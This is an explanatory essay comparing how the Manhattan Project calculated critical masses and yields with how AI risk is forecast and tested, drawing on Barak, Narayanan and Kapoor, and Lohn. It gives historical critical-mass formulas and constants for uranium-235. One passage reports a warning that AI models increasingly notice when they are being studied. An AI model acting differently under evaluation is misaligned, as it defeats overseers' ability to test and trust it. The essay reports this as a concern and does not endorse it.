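# Calculable bombs and opaque neural networks: how far nuclear analogies help in bounding AI risk

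## What is the difference between calculating a bomb and testing a neural network?

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting atomic nuclei. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents, turns an input into an output using a great many numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on data. The two machines have almost nothing in common, but people who worry about catastrophe often compare them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes such comparisons made after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

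Most of that debate is about who can get hold of the materials and whether anyone can tell peaceful use from military use. A less familiar difference is how much the builders can predict. Physicists knew a good deal about the bomb before one existed, while the developers of a large neural network learn most of what it will do by training and testing it.

### Fission, critical mass and yield

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases tens of millions of times more energy per atom than a chemical reaction. It also releases neutrons, usually two or three, and their average number per fission is called the neutron multiplicity, ν. If those neutrons split further nuclei, they start a chain reaction.

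Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor k, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is 0.9. If k is 2, eighty generations produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb this takes less than a millionth of a second.

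A neutron inside a lump of uranium may cause a fission, be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it, bounce off a nucleus, or escape through the surface. Physicists express the chance of each reaction as a cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to the neutron, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives 1.2 barns as the best current value for fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons. At the density of uranium metal, this means a fast neutron travels about 17 centimetres on average before it causes a fission. Most neutrons escape from a small lump well before travelling that far. A smaller share escapes from a larger lump, because the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius and the surface only as the square.

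The critical mass is the smallest amount of material, in a given shape and surroundings, that sustains a chain reaction. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 it is 46 kilograms, a ball less than 20 centimetres across. It can be that small because each fission releases more than two neutrons, so more than half can be lost without stopping the reaction, and because neutrons zigzag through the metal as they scatter.

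Yield is the energy an explosion releases, stated as the equivalent mass of TNT. It is harder to calculate than the critical mass because it depends on how much of the material fissions before the heat blows the lump apart and k drops below 1.

### How a network gets its weights

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f(x; w). Here x is the input, for instance a stretch of text, and w is the list of weights, which in a large language model runs to billions of numbers or more. The weights start out random. In the main phase of training, a program feeds in text, compares the network's guess at the next word or word fragment with the real one, and computes the loss L(w), the average prediction error. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the program takes a step that way:

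w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η sets the size of the step and ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Later phases of training take the same kind of step towards other targets, such as good example answers, human ratings, or tasks whose results a program can check.

A trained network is opaque in the sense that anyone who has the file can print every weight, but can't tell from the numbers whether the network gives sound medical advice or will help forge a prescription. No programmer writes any of the weights, so none comes with a meaning attached. The network's behaviour comes from huge numbers of weights acting together, and the same weight may play a part in answers about both chemistry and cooking.

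The law governing a neural network is also well known, since it consists of multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. Anyone with a computer can calculate the output from an input and the weights, but only by running the network. Physicists have a shortcut for the bomb. They don't have to follow 10²⁴ neutrons one at a time, because all uranium-235 nuclei are alike and a handful of averages determine how the whole lump behaves. A network's weights are not interchangeable in this way. Researchers do have something closer to a handful of averages for the loss, in the scaling laws they fit to smaller training runs, but they have nothing like that for behaviour in general.

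Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, suspects that the difficulty is permanent. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) expects the algorithms inside AI systems to be inherently "messy", so that a description simple enough for a person to follow would fail too often to rely on. He doesn't think this makes safety hopeless, because people already keep companies and software in line without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications and contracts. If he is right, understanding the algorithms can't provide assurance, and it remains open how much assurance other methods can provide.

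### Calculating, extrapolating, testing

First-principles calculation means predicting how a whole device behaves from a known law and constants measured on its parts. For the bomb, the important constants came from work with accelerators and very small samples. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, also planned integral experiments, which are measurements on assembled lumps of metal. But as Chadwick recounts, enriched uranium and plutonium began to arrive in substantial amounts only in late 1944 and 1945, so most of the design work relied on the constants.

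A bomb calculation can still give the wrong answer, and it will if one of its constants is wrong. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls used an incorrect fission cross-section of 10 barns and so got an incorrect critical mass of 0.6 kilograms. An incomplete account of the device can mislead just as badly. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15.

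Extrapolation works differently. An analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Barak (2025), in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, does this with data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In the data Barak used, that length had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps as fast as every three among models released after 2024. He rounds to six, so that

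H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/6)

with t in months and H₀ the length at the start. After a year the horizon has quadrupled.

The starting level H₀ is uncertain. GPT-5 managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 26 minutes at 80%, and Barak thinks the figure drops a good deal further when systems move from tidy benchmarks to messy real work. He is more confident in the slope, but the formula doesn't explain why it should hold. Computing power, staff and investment have all grown exponentially over the same years. That growth can't continue indefinitely, and its slowing could flatten the trend, while AI systems that take over AI research could steepen it. A nuclear calculation can use wrong constants or leave something out, but it explains why the answer should be what it is, whereas a fitted trend is supported only by its match to past data.

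The two methods can work together. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the example of asteroids. They explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from their frequency to that of large ones nobody has seen, and can use physics to estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. This gives a usable probability for an event without precedent in human history. They say this works because asteroid impact is a purely physical system. They see no comparable way to model the unknowns in AI, which are about technological progress and governance.

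The remaining option is to test the finished network through an evaluation, in which someone runs it on chosen inputs and records the outputs. Much of the appeal is that this requires no theory of the network's internals. But a calculation can be done before the device exists, whereas an evaluation can be done only after training, so "in advance" now means before release at best. An evaluation also covers only the inputs and conditions that the testers thought of. Trained networks, unlike uranium, may also behave differently when they are being measured. Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, reported a warning from the International AI Safety Report that testing before release is getting harder because models are increasingly aware that they are being studied.

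### Predictions and bounds

It is easy to confuse a prediction with a risk bound. A prediction is a best estimate of what will happen, while a risk bound is a justified claim that the probability or size of a harm does not exceed a given value.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to distinguish a prediction from a bound. An observer has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. She might reasonably predict a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, the share among the faces she has seen. Only one face certainly has a star, so her evidence positively supports a probability of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The four faces that she hasn't seen to be blank could all have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility, and it equals one minus the Belief in the opposite outcome. If the observer needs a bound, she has to use 4/6.

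The gap can be much wider than that. Suppose an expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.25. In one of Lohn's versions, the expert assigns 0.25 to certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 0.75 to certainty that it won't, and nothing to ignorance. In another, the figures are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same in both, so the stated probability is too. But Plausibility is 0.25 in the first version and 0.997 in the second, where the expert has ruled out almost nothing. Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as limits on a probability, particularly when an analyst combines experts who contradict each other. The die example therefore shows what a bound is but does not give a method for finding one.

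A rough bound can still be useful. If a store of uranium holds a tenth of the calculated critical mass, it is well below critical mass even if the calculation is off by 50%. A precise forecast with no reasons behind it doesn't bound the risk at all. The reasons can also be mistaken, a problem called argument uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that the final probability should include the chance of error in the risk assessment, and that this chance often dominates when the calculated risk is very small. They add, as a corollary, that no one can use a model to estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

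### Barak's contrast

Barak (2023) compared the atomic bomb with AI in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, written in August 2023 after reading Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Barak was struck that a bomb so hard to build had been relatively easy to estimate. The government approved the project, which employed more than 100,000 people, mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, when nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction and very little uranium-235 had been separated. Several physicists had worked out the critical mass and the size of a bomb to within an order of magnitude, and they had a rough idea of plutonium's potential for fission before anyone had made the element.

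The record mostly supports him. Chadwick quotes the US National Academy of Sciences, which in 1941 called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". He also found a Cambridge report from December 1940, the month in which chemists and physicists at Berkeley discovered plutonium. In it, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather already expected plutonium to have a smaller critical radius than uranium-235. But "order of magnitude" understates the error in the very first attempt, since 46 kilograms is more than 70 times 0.6 kilograms.

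Barak thinks near-term progress on particular AI benchmarks is fairly predictable, but that it is harder to forecast further ahead or to say what a benchmark score will mean in the world. He objects to the opinion polls of scientists and other doubtful calculations often used for these harder forecasts, because they put a percentage on an outcome without the analysis to justify it. He calls this "cargo cult science", meaning work that has the outward form of science but lacks the substance.

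Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint more systematically a year later. A forecaster can base a probability on the frequency of similar past events, a reliable model, or personal judgement. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no class of similar events and no reliable model, so only judgement remains. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of answers running from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38%. The two medians were this far apart even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. There is still a case for writing such estimates down, because a specific number is easier to dispute than a vague feeling, but doing so doesn't make them bounds on the risk.

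Barak compares the physics of a nuclear device with the future capabilities of AI as a whole and their effects on society. This mismatch is a weakness that affects everything built on the comparison. The nuclear counterpart of his AI question would be something like how many countries would have the bomb by 1970, which no one could work out from nuclear cross-sections. His essay notes that the United States badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. A fair comparison would be between a device and a trained network, or between nuclear danger and AI danger in the world.

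Barak has not explicitly changed his mind since, and the titles of his recent posts, up to October 2026, show no return to the subject. He kept his own AI forecasts qualitative in 2023, but by January 2025, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he expected "AGI level" technical capabilities, meaning roughly human-level ability across the board, within two to four years. That November he extrapolated METR's trend to economic growth, while calling all the numbers very rough. Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, reports that capabilities are still improving exponentially, though the title labels the graphs fake. In July 2026, Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, declines to give a timeline, says that uncertainty about AI grows exponentially with time, and relies on careful monitoring and evaluation, during training and after release, to reveal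 whether misbehaviour is getting worse. This fits the 2023 essay fairly well, because he extrapolates when it is useful, tests where he can, and does not claim to have calculated anything.

If it is broadly right that a bomb's behaviour follows from a few measured constants in a way that a trained network's does not, the nuclear analogy could still mislead people about AI risk in two opposite ways. It might suggest that AI has something like a critical mass, a threshold that experts can compute beforehand and stay below with a margin, and so lead people to overestimate how well the risk can be bounded in advance. Or it might set a standard of proof that only physics can meet, and so lead people to dismiss bounds they could get by testing or by limiting what a system can reach. The question is which of these errors the analogy encourages, for which harms, and at what point before a system's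 release.

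## How was the critical mass calculated before any bomb existed?

By the first conference at Los Alamos in April 1943, physicists already had a formula for the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235, meaning one with nothing around it to send escaping neutrons back. They had far too little uranium-235 to make such a sphere and check the formula. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US account of the project, explains that theoretical work of this kind let the laboratory plan and make decisions before it had enough material for large experiments.

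Poorly known constants in the formula limited the accuracy of critical mass calculations in 1943. Chadwick puts the uncertainty at 25 to 50% or more for the fission cross-section and 15% or more for the neutron multiplicity.

### Why the radius depends on two distances

According to Smyth, the theorists began by treating the spread of neutrons through the metal like the spread of heat. On this approach the size of a critical sphere depends on two average distances, which physicists call mean free paths. If n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre, they are

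l_F = 1/(nσ_F) and l_T = 1/(nσ_T)

The fission mean free path, l_F, is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, about 17 centimetres. The transport mean free path, l_T, is the average distance it travels before a collision of any kind deflects it, about 4 centimetres.

The transport cross-section σ_T needs some care, because a neutron that glances off a nucleus and carries on almost straight ahead is nearly as likely to escape as before. Physicists therefore discount such glancing collisions:

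σ_T = σ_non + (1 − ⟨cos θ⟩)σ_el

Here σ_el is the cross-section for elastic scattering, in which the neutron bounces off the nucleus, and θ is the angle through which it turns. σ_non is the cross-section for all other interactions, including fission. With Chadwick's modern values, the formula gives 3.25 + 0.45 × 3.56, or about 4.85 barns.

The critical radius depends on how far a neutron gets from its starting point before it causes a fission. The neutron travels about 17 centimetres in total, but it zigzags, so it ends up closer to the start than that. After N steps of length l in random directions, it is typically about l√N away. A neutron takes about four 4-centimetre steps before it causes a fission, so it ends up roughly 8 centimetres from where it started. This distance is √(l_F l_T), the geometric mean of the total path l_F and the step length l_T, and it sets the scale of the sphere.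 If either length increases, more neutrons escape and the sphere has to be bigger.

The neutron multiplicity ν also matters. Each fission uses up one neutron and releases ν, for a net gain of ν − 1, and a larger gain can make up for more leakage. In a sphere that is exactly critical, gain and leakage balance everywhere, so the neutron density φ satisfies

∇²φ + κ²φ = 0, with κ² = 3(ν − 1)/(l_F l_T)

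The solution for a sphere is sin(κr)/r, which is greatest at the centre and first reaches zero at r = π/κ. If the density is zero at the surface, the critical radius is therefore

r_c = (π/√3) · √(l_F l_T/(ν − 1))

In reality the density isn't zero at the surface, because neutrons are streaming out through it. The heat analogy also works well only for objects much larger than the distance between collisions, and this sphere isn't. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, set out a correction at the conference. It multiplies the radius by

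f = 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T)

The critical mass is then the volume of the sphere times its density, M_c = (4/3)πr_c³ρ.

### A worked example

Chadwick supplies today's best constants for neutrons of 1.5 million electronvolts, about the average energy of the neutrons that cause fission in a critical sphere. They are σ_F = 1.24 barns, σ_T = 5.0 barns, ν = 2.57 and ρ = 18.9 grams per cubic centimetre. At that density a cubic centimetre contains 4.84 × 10²² nuclei, so

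l_F = 16.7 cm and l_T = 4.1 cm

√(16.7 × 4.1/1.57) ≈ 6.6 cm

Multiplying by π/√3, which is about 1.81, gives an uncorrected radius of 12.0 centimetres. Bethe's correction factor comes to 0.74, which reduces the radius to about 8.9 centimetres and the mass to about 55 kilograms. Without the correction, the mass would be about 137 kilograms, about two and a half times as much.

A modern simulation, which follows neutrons of many energies through the metal, gives 46 kilograms. The formula overestimates the mass by about a fifth but the radius by only 6%, because mass is proportional to the cube of the radius. This is very good for a one-line formula that assumes every neutron has the same energy. The assumption works because the fission cross-section of uranium-235 is fairly constant across the relevant energies.

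### How errors in the constants carry through

In the formula, a 1% increase in σ_T from its modern value lowers the critical mass by about 0.7%. The same increase in the fission cross-section lowers it by about 2.3%, and in the multiplicity ν by about 3.7%. The multiplicity has the largest effect because the critical mass depends on it only through the surplus ν − 1, and raising ν by 1% from 2.57 raises that surplus by about 1.6%.

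A large error in the fission cross-section changes the calculated critical mass by a much larger factor. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns in 1940, which was about eight times too large. Changing that one number to 1.24 barns raises the 1943 formula's result from 0.44 kilograms to about 68. Their other constants were also wrong, but those errors partly offset one another.

Chadwick put the constants used in each historical estimate into the 1943 formula. The results are below, next to the masses from the original documents.

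| Estimate | σ_F (barns) | ν | σ_T (barns) | Density (g/cm³) | Formula (kg) | Reported (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "most likely" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "pessimistic" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 44.5 | 43 |
| US National Academy, 1941, one case | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
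| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 19 | 77 | 60 |
| Bethe, October 1943 | 1.6 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 85 | 83 |
| Serber's constants, March 1945 | 1.34 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 66 | none |
| Modern constants | 1.24 | 2.57 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 55 | 46 (simulation) |

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron (not the author of the 2021 paper), was a member of the MAUD Committee, the British scientific group that studied whether a bomb was feasible. He realised that 10 barns had to be far too high for the fission cross-section. An American measurement implied only about 0.4 barns, and Niels Bohr had argued that for fast neutrons the cross-section shouldn't exceed the geometric size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. James Chadwick guessed that the American figure was too low and had his laboratory in Liverpool measure the cross-section again.

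The committee's range of 9 to 43 kilograms falls just short of the modern value of 46. The National Academy's full range, 2 to 100 kilograms, includes that value but is too wide to be much help in planning a factory. In February 1942 Gregory Breit and J. Robert Oppenheimer estimated 5 kilograms. Little more than a year later Oppenheimer, by then director of Los Alamos, reported 60.

Even so, physicists were justifiably confident that a bomb was possible. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, the chance of producing an explosive reaction was 99%. A bomb is possible whether the critical mass is 2 kilograms or 100 kilograms, although the larger mass requires fifty times as much separated uranium. An estimate too rough for planning production could therefore still be good enough for deciding to go ahead.

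### Measuring the constants

No theory could supply the values of these constants, 1.24 barns and 2.57 neutrons. Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 theory of fission could predict that uranium-238, the common isotope, would fission only when struck by neutrons above about a million electronvolts. Theorists also correctly expected ν to change little with the energy of the incoming neutron. Even today, Chadwick explains, specialists recommend values after weighing the measurements, and often use theory to fill in values at energies that nobody has measured.

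The fission threshold in uranium-238 let experimenters measure uranium-235 before anyone had a good separated sample. With neutrons below a million electronvolts, nearly all fissions in natural uranium come from the 0.7% that is uranium-235. An experimenter could therefore count the fissions in natural uranium and divide by that share to estimate the rate for pure uranium-235. This did not work at higher energies, where most of the fissions came from uranium-238.

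At the April conference John Manley set out what Los Alamos had to measure. His list included the number and energies of the neutrons released in fission, the angles at which neutrons scatter, and the cross-sections for fission, capture and scattering at every energy from zero to about 5 million electronvolts. The laboratory took apart four university accelerators, two from Wisconsin and one each from Illinois and Harvard, and had them running again in New Mexico by July. For one early comparison of fission rates, the experimenters had only 35 micrograms of uranium-235.

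Most early measurements of the fission cross-section were too high because neutrons bounced off material around the apparatus and then struck the sample at lower energies, where uranium-235 fissions more readily. Averaging more readings doesn't remove this kind of error, and several groups could agree and all be wrong. The Los Alamos teams did better by comparing the number of fissions with the number of collisions between neutrons and hydrogen, whose cross-section they had measured carefully. By 1944 they had lowered the figure for neutrons near 1.5 million electronvolts to about 1.3 barns, within about 6% of today's value.

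The multiplicity caused more alarm. At the April conference Oppenheimer used Enrico Fermi's value of 2.2. That autumn Fermi reported a new measurement of 2.0, and the theorists adopted it at once because of his reputation. Oppenheimer told General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that even this small change meant 40% more material. For a bare sphere with Oppenheimer's April constants, the formula gives an increase of about 50%. Fermi's revision was in the wrong direction. In June 1944 two Los Alamos physicists, Snyder and Williams, measured 2.44 for fission by slow neutrons. The modern value is 2.41, and the value for fast neutrons is slightly higher.

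With the formula, a physicist can see that an error of 0.2 in ν matters a great deal and that the same percentage error in the transport cross-section matters much less. When Fermi's figure for ν dropped, Oppenheimer sent Emilio Segrè to Chicago to measure it independently, and other groups worked on measuring it by other methods. But a formula can rank errors only in the quantities it contains. Robert Wilson, who later led the research physics division, recalled being "constantly plagued by worry about some unpredicted or overlooked mechanism" in the nuclear physics.

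### Agreement by luck

Oppenheimer's 1943 estimate of 60 kilograms is close to the 66 that follows from Robert Serber's much better constants of 1945. Chadwick attributes the agreement to luck. The 1943 value for the fission cross-section was too high, which lowers the calculated critical mass, and the value for ν was too low, which raises it.

Correcting the constants one at a time shows the cancellation. Oppenheimer's values give 77 kilograms. Using the modern fission cross-section alone raises this to about 119, and using the modern ν alone lowers it to about 40. Correcting both gives about 64, not far from the original figure. Correcting only the fission cross-section would therefore have made the answer much worse.

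The estimate also contained an arithmetic error, since Oppenheimer's stated constants give 77 kilograms, not 60. Chadwick wonders whether this was Oppenheimer's well-known carelessness with sums. The error happened to bring the figure closer to the true value, so the early estimate is weak evidence that Los Alamos could calculate critical masses accurately in 1943. Better evidence comes from how the constants improved and from the results of tests once the laboratory had metal.

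### Measuring the parts and measuring the whole

Physicists call measurements of individual constants differential and experiments on an assembled whole integral. Chadwick has worked out the uncertainty in the critical mass calculated from differential data alone. The estimate was 60 (+210, −33) kilograms at the start of the Los Alamos work, a range from 27 to 270 kilograms, and 66 ± 14 kilograms by spring 1945.

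He reconstructed most of these error bars himself, because wartime reports rarely gave a numerical uncertainty for a critical mass. The exception he found is a March 1943 memorandum in which Richard Tolman estimated 30 ± 15 kilograms.

The 1945 figure was much more precise, but its range of 52 to 80 kilograms excludes the modern value of 46. If ±14 means one standard deviation, a miss of this size is not extraordinary. But anyone who took 52 kilograms as a safe lower limit would have been dangerously wrong, since a mass they believed to be subcritical could have sustained a chain reaction. Better constants would have removed only part of the error. With today's constants, the formula gives 55 kilograms instead of 66, and the remaining 9 or so come from the formula itself. Chadwick calculated the ±14 by carrying the uncertainty in the constants through the formula, so it can't include the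 formula's own error. This is a small example of argument uncertainty, in a case where the physics was well understood.

Los Alamos checked its calculations against integral experiments. Chadwick (2021) notes in *Foreword*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the wartime laboratory, that it had neither the time nor the material to measure a bare critical mass directly. Experimenters measured assemblies that were below critical or surrounded by a reflector, and calculated from these what a bare sphere would need. Their 1945 result was 50.8 ± 2.5 kilograms, which is 9% above the modern value and closer to it than the 66 kilograms calculated from the 1945 constants.

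The modern value of 46 kilograms also depends partly on experiment. Physicists calibrated the data behind it to Godiva, a bare assembly of highly enriched uranium that Los Alamos measured in the early 1950s. Today's nuclear constants alone leave an uncertainty of ±1.7 kilograms, and the Godiva measurement determines the value about ten times more precisely. Chadwick still thinks the wartime work on the constants was worthwhile, because physicists could use the same cross-sections to simulate many other devices, including civilian reactors. An integral experiment is more accurate for the assembly being tested but less useful for predicting how a different one will behave.

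### Chicago Pile-1

The first self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942, came before the Los Alamos conference and relied much more on integral measurement. Fermi's team achieved it at the University of Chicago with Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of natural uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. Spacing the uranium in lumps reduces the number of neutrons that uranium-238 absorbs as they slow.

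Physicists knew the cross-sections only in part, so they could not calculate the best arrangement from them and, as Smyth explains, experimented directly instead. They built smaller test piles, each too small to sustain a reaction, and measured how quickly the neutrons from a source died away with distance. From this they could work out the multiplication factor k that the same arrangement would have if it were infinitely large, with no surface for neutrons to escape through. The value was about 1.07 for uranium metal, and 1.04 or 1.03 for the oxide, depending on the grade of graphite. Because these values were only slightly above 1, the full pile had to be big enough to lose very few neutrons.

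Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report released ten years later, describes how the team tracked the growing pile's approach to the critical point. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously. Each night the team left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and each morning they measured its activity, A. The closer the pile was to critical, the more each neutron multiplied, so A rose, and in theory it would become infinite at the critical point.

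The exact point where a steeply rising curve will become infinite is hard to judge, so Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is an effective radius that allows for the pile's irregular shape. If k for the infinite arrangement were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to R² and this ratio would stay constant. With k above 1, the ratio had to fall to zero at the critical size.

| Layers built | Effective radius R (cm) | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
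|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 128 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 200 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 265 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 308 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 332 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 344 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. Its bend is also reassuring, because anyone who extended the early data in a straight line would have expected criticality too soon and been careful too early. A line through the points for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at about layer 48, one through 36 and 45 at about layer 53, and one through 51 and 54 at about layer 56.

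This extrapolation had a stronger basis than a trend line such as the one METR fits to the length of software tasks. Fermi knew from diffusion theory which quantity to plot, why it had to fall, and what would happen when it reached zero. He was also extrapolating over only the last few layers of the same pile whose behavior he wanted to predict, with new readings as it grew.

The team had planned for larger errors. They built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile fell short of critical. Smyth reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Predictions from the test piles were much closer. Fermi's comparison of the finished pile with the test data implies that the test piles predicted an effective critical radius of about 367 centimetres. The observed radius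 was 355 centimetres, so the error was about 3%. The values of k from the test piles were too low by 0.003 or 0.004.

Well before the pile reached the layer at which it would become critical, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below critical. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to measure how close it was. On 1 December, according to *Computations Forecast Success*, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the finished pile and were certain it would sustain a reaction once the cadmium rods were removed. They locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi.

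The next day Fermi had the last cadmium rod pulled out by another 12 inches. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told the physicist Arthur Compton beforehand, "This is going to do it. Now it will become self-sustaining." The neutron count would show whether he was right. Below the critical point, the count rises after each withdrawal and then levels off, while above it the count keeps growing exponentially. On 2 December the recorder traced an exponential rise.

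With all the cadmium out, the 57-layer pile had a k of about 1.0006, and its intensity doubled roughly every minute. The growth was this slow because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons are released at the instant of fission, but about 0.65% come from the fragments seconds or even minutes later. At k = 1.0006 a reaction needs about 1,150 generations to double. A generation in a graphite pile lasts around a thousandth of a second, so if every neutron had been released at once, the intensity would have doubled about every second. But k exceeded 1 by only 0.06%, much less than the 0.65% share of delayed neutrons, so the reaction couldn't grow until they arrived. Fermi found that with a control rod one centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took hours to change appreciably, and an operator could hold the pile steady by hand.

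Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, conclude in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that understanding, rather than visible safety measures, averted disaster in Chicago. The team did understand the pile, but Fermi also describes safety rods that weights would pull into it if the neutron intensity passed a set limit. The team ended the first run at about half a watt. On 12 December they ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation reaching the street outside.

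## How well did calculation predict yields, and what did it miss?

Fermi's team could stop the pile by putting the cadmium back, but in a bomb the explosion stops the reaction. The yield depends on how far the reaction gets before the material flies apart, and Los Alamos found it much harder to calculate than a critical mass. By spring 1945 its calculated critical mass for uranium-235 was about 43% above the modern value. The plutonium device it exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 was the first whose yield it had to predict, and the yield was four or five times higher than most of its scientists expected.

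### Why yield is harder to calculate

Physicists can calculate a critical mass for material that stays still. In an explosion, the metal heats up and expands, and more neutrons escape as it becomes less dense. A yield calculation has to follow the neutrons and the metal's motion together, because each affects the other.

A small error in predicting when the reaction ends causes a large error in the predicted yield. Suppose the number of fissions doubles every generation. Half the energy comes from the last generation and 99.9% from the last ten, so the yield would halve if the material flew apart one generation sooner. In a real explosion, growth slows before it stops because k falls as the metal expands, but most of the energy still comes near the end.

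The physicists had measured cross-sections at ordinary temperatures, but they could not heat metal to the temperature of a nuclear explosion, so they had to work out its behaviour at that temperature from theory.

Several theorists still derived short formulas for yield. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, examined those by Frisch and Peierls in 1940, by Serber in April 1943, and by Bethe and Richard Feynman later that year. In all three, yield depends on the amount of fissile material, the size of the sphere, how fast neutrons are multiplying when the explosion starts, and how far the sphere can expand before it is no longer critical. Once their definitions of the radius are matched, the formulas differ only by a constant factor.

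These formulas all simplify heavily. Bethe and Feynman considered a bare sphere of uniform density and assumed a simple rule for how the multiplication slows as the sphere grows. In Britain, Maurice Pryce and Paul Dirac worked out this slowing in more detail and got a similar formula. Serber's version applies to a sphere only slightly above critical, and Oppenheimer was unhappy with how casually it treated the expansion. Frisch and Peierls took their constant from "a rough calculation" that has since been lost. The agreement between the formulas suggests that it was fairly easy to find out which quantities matter, but not that anyone knew their values in a real weapon.

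Frisch and Peierls also made the first estimate of a bomb's yield, 10 kilotons, which Lestone and Rosen note is within about a factor of two of the yields of both bombs used in the war. But the bomb that Frisch and Peierls had in mind would not have exploded. It contained about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which they took to be several times the critical mass, but the critical mass of a bare sphere is about nine times that amount.

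### The uranium bomb

By 1945 Los Alamos had two bomb designs. In Little Boy, a gun fired one piece of uranium at another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. In Fat Man, explosives squeezed a plutonium core until it became supercritical, a method called implosion.

In May 1945 the Target Committee (1945), which was choosing Japanese cities to bomb, needed to know the bombs' yields to set the height at which each should explode. It noted that no one could predict the yields accurately. For Little Boy it planned fuses for either 5 or 15 kilotons, and given what it knew then, it would have used the setting for 5.

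The United States dropped Little Boy on Hiroshima on 6 August without having tested the complete weapon. Carr's history of the plutonium test, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), says that Los Alamos had rigorously tested every component and that its criticality experiments had confirmed the design was reliable. OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, an account from the US Department of Energy, explains that a full test was also impractical because there was only enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

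The confidence that the bomb would explode didn't extend to the size of the explosion. Two weeks before Hiroshima, General Groves told his superiors in a memorandum that he expected more than 10 kilotons and that the yield could well be as much as 30 (Groves (1945), in *Plan of Operations*). The yield is still uncertain, because the bomb exploded over a city rather than an instrumented test site. Malik (1985), in *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, combined evidence from blast, heat and radiation to reach 15 kilotons, with outside limits of 20% either way. A later reassessment of the radiation that survivors received, described by RERF, the Japanese-American institute that studies their health, gives 16 ± 2 kilotons. Both estimates fall within Groves's range, though the top of that range was three times the bottom.

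### Trinity

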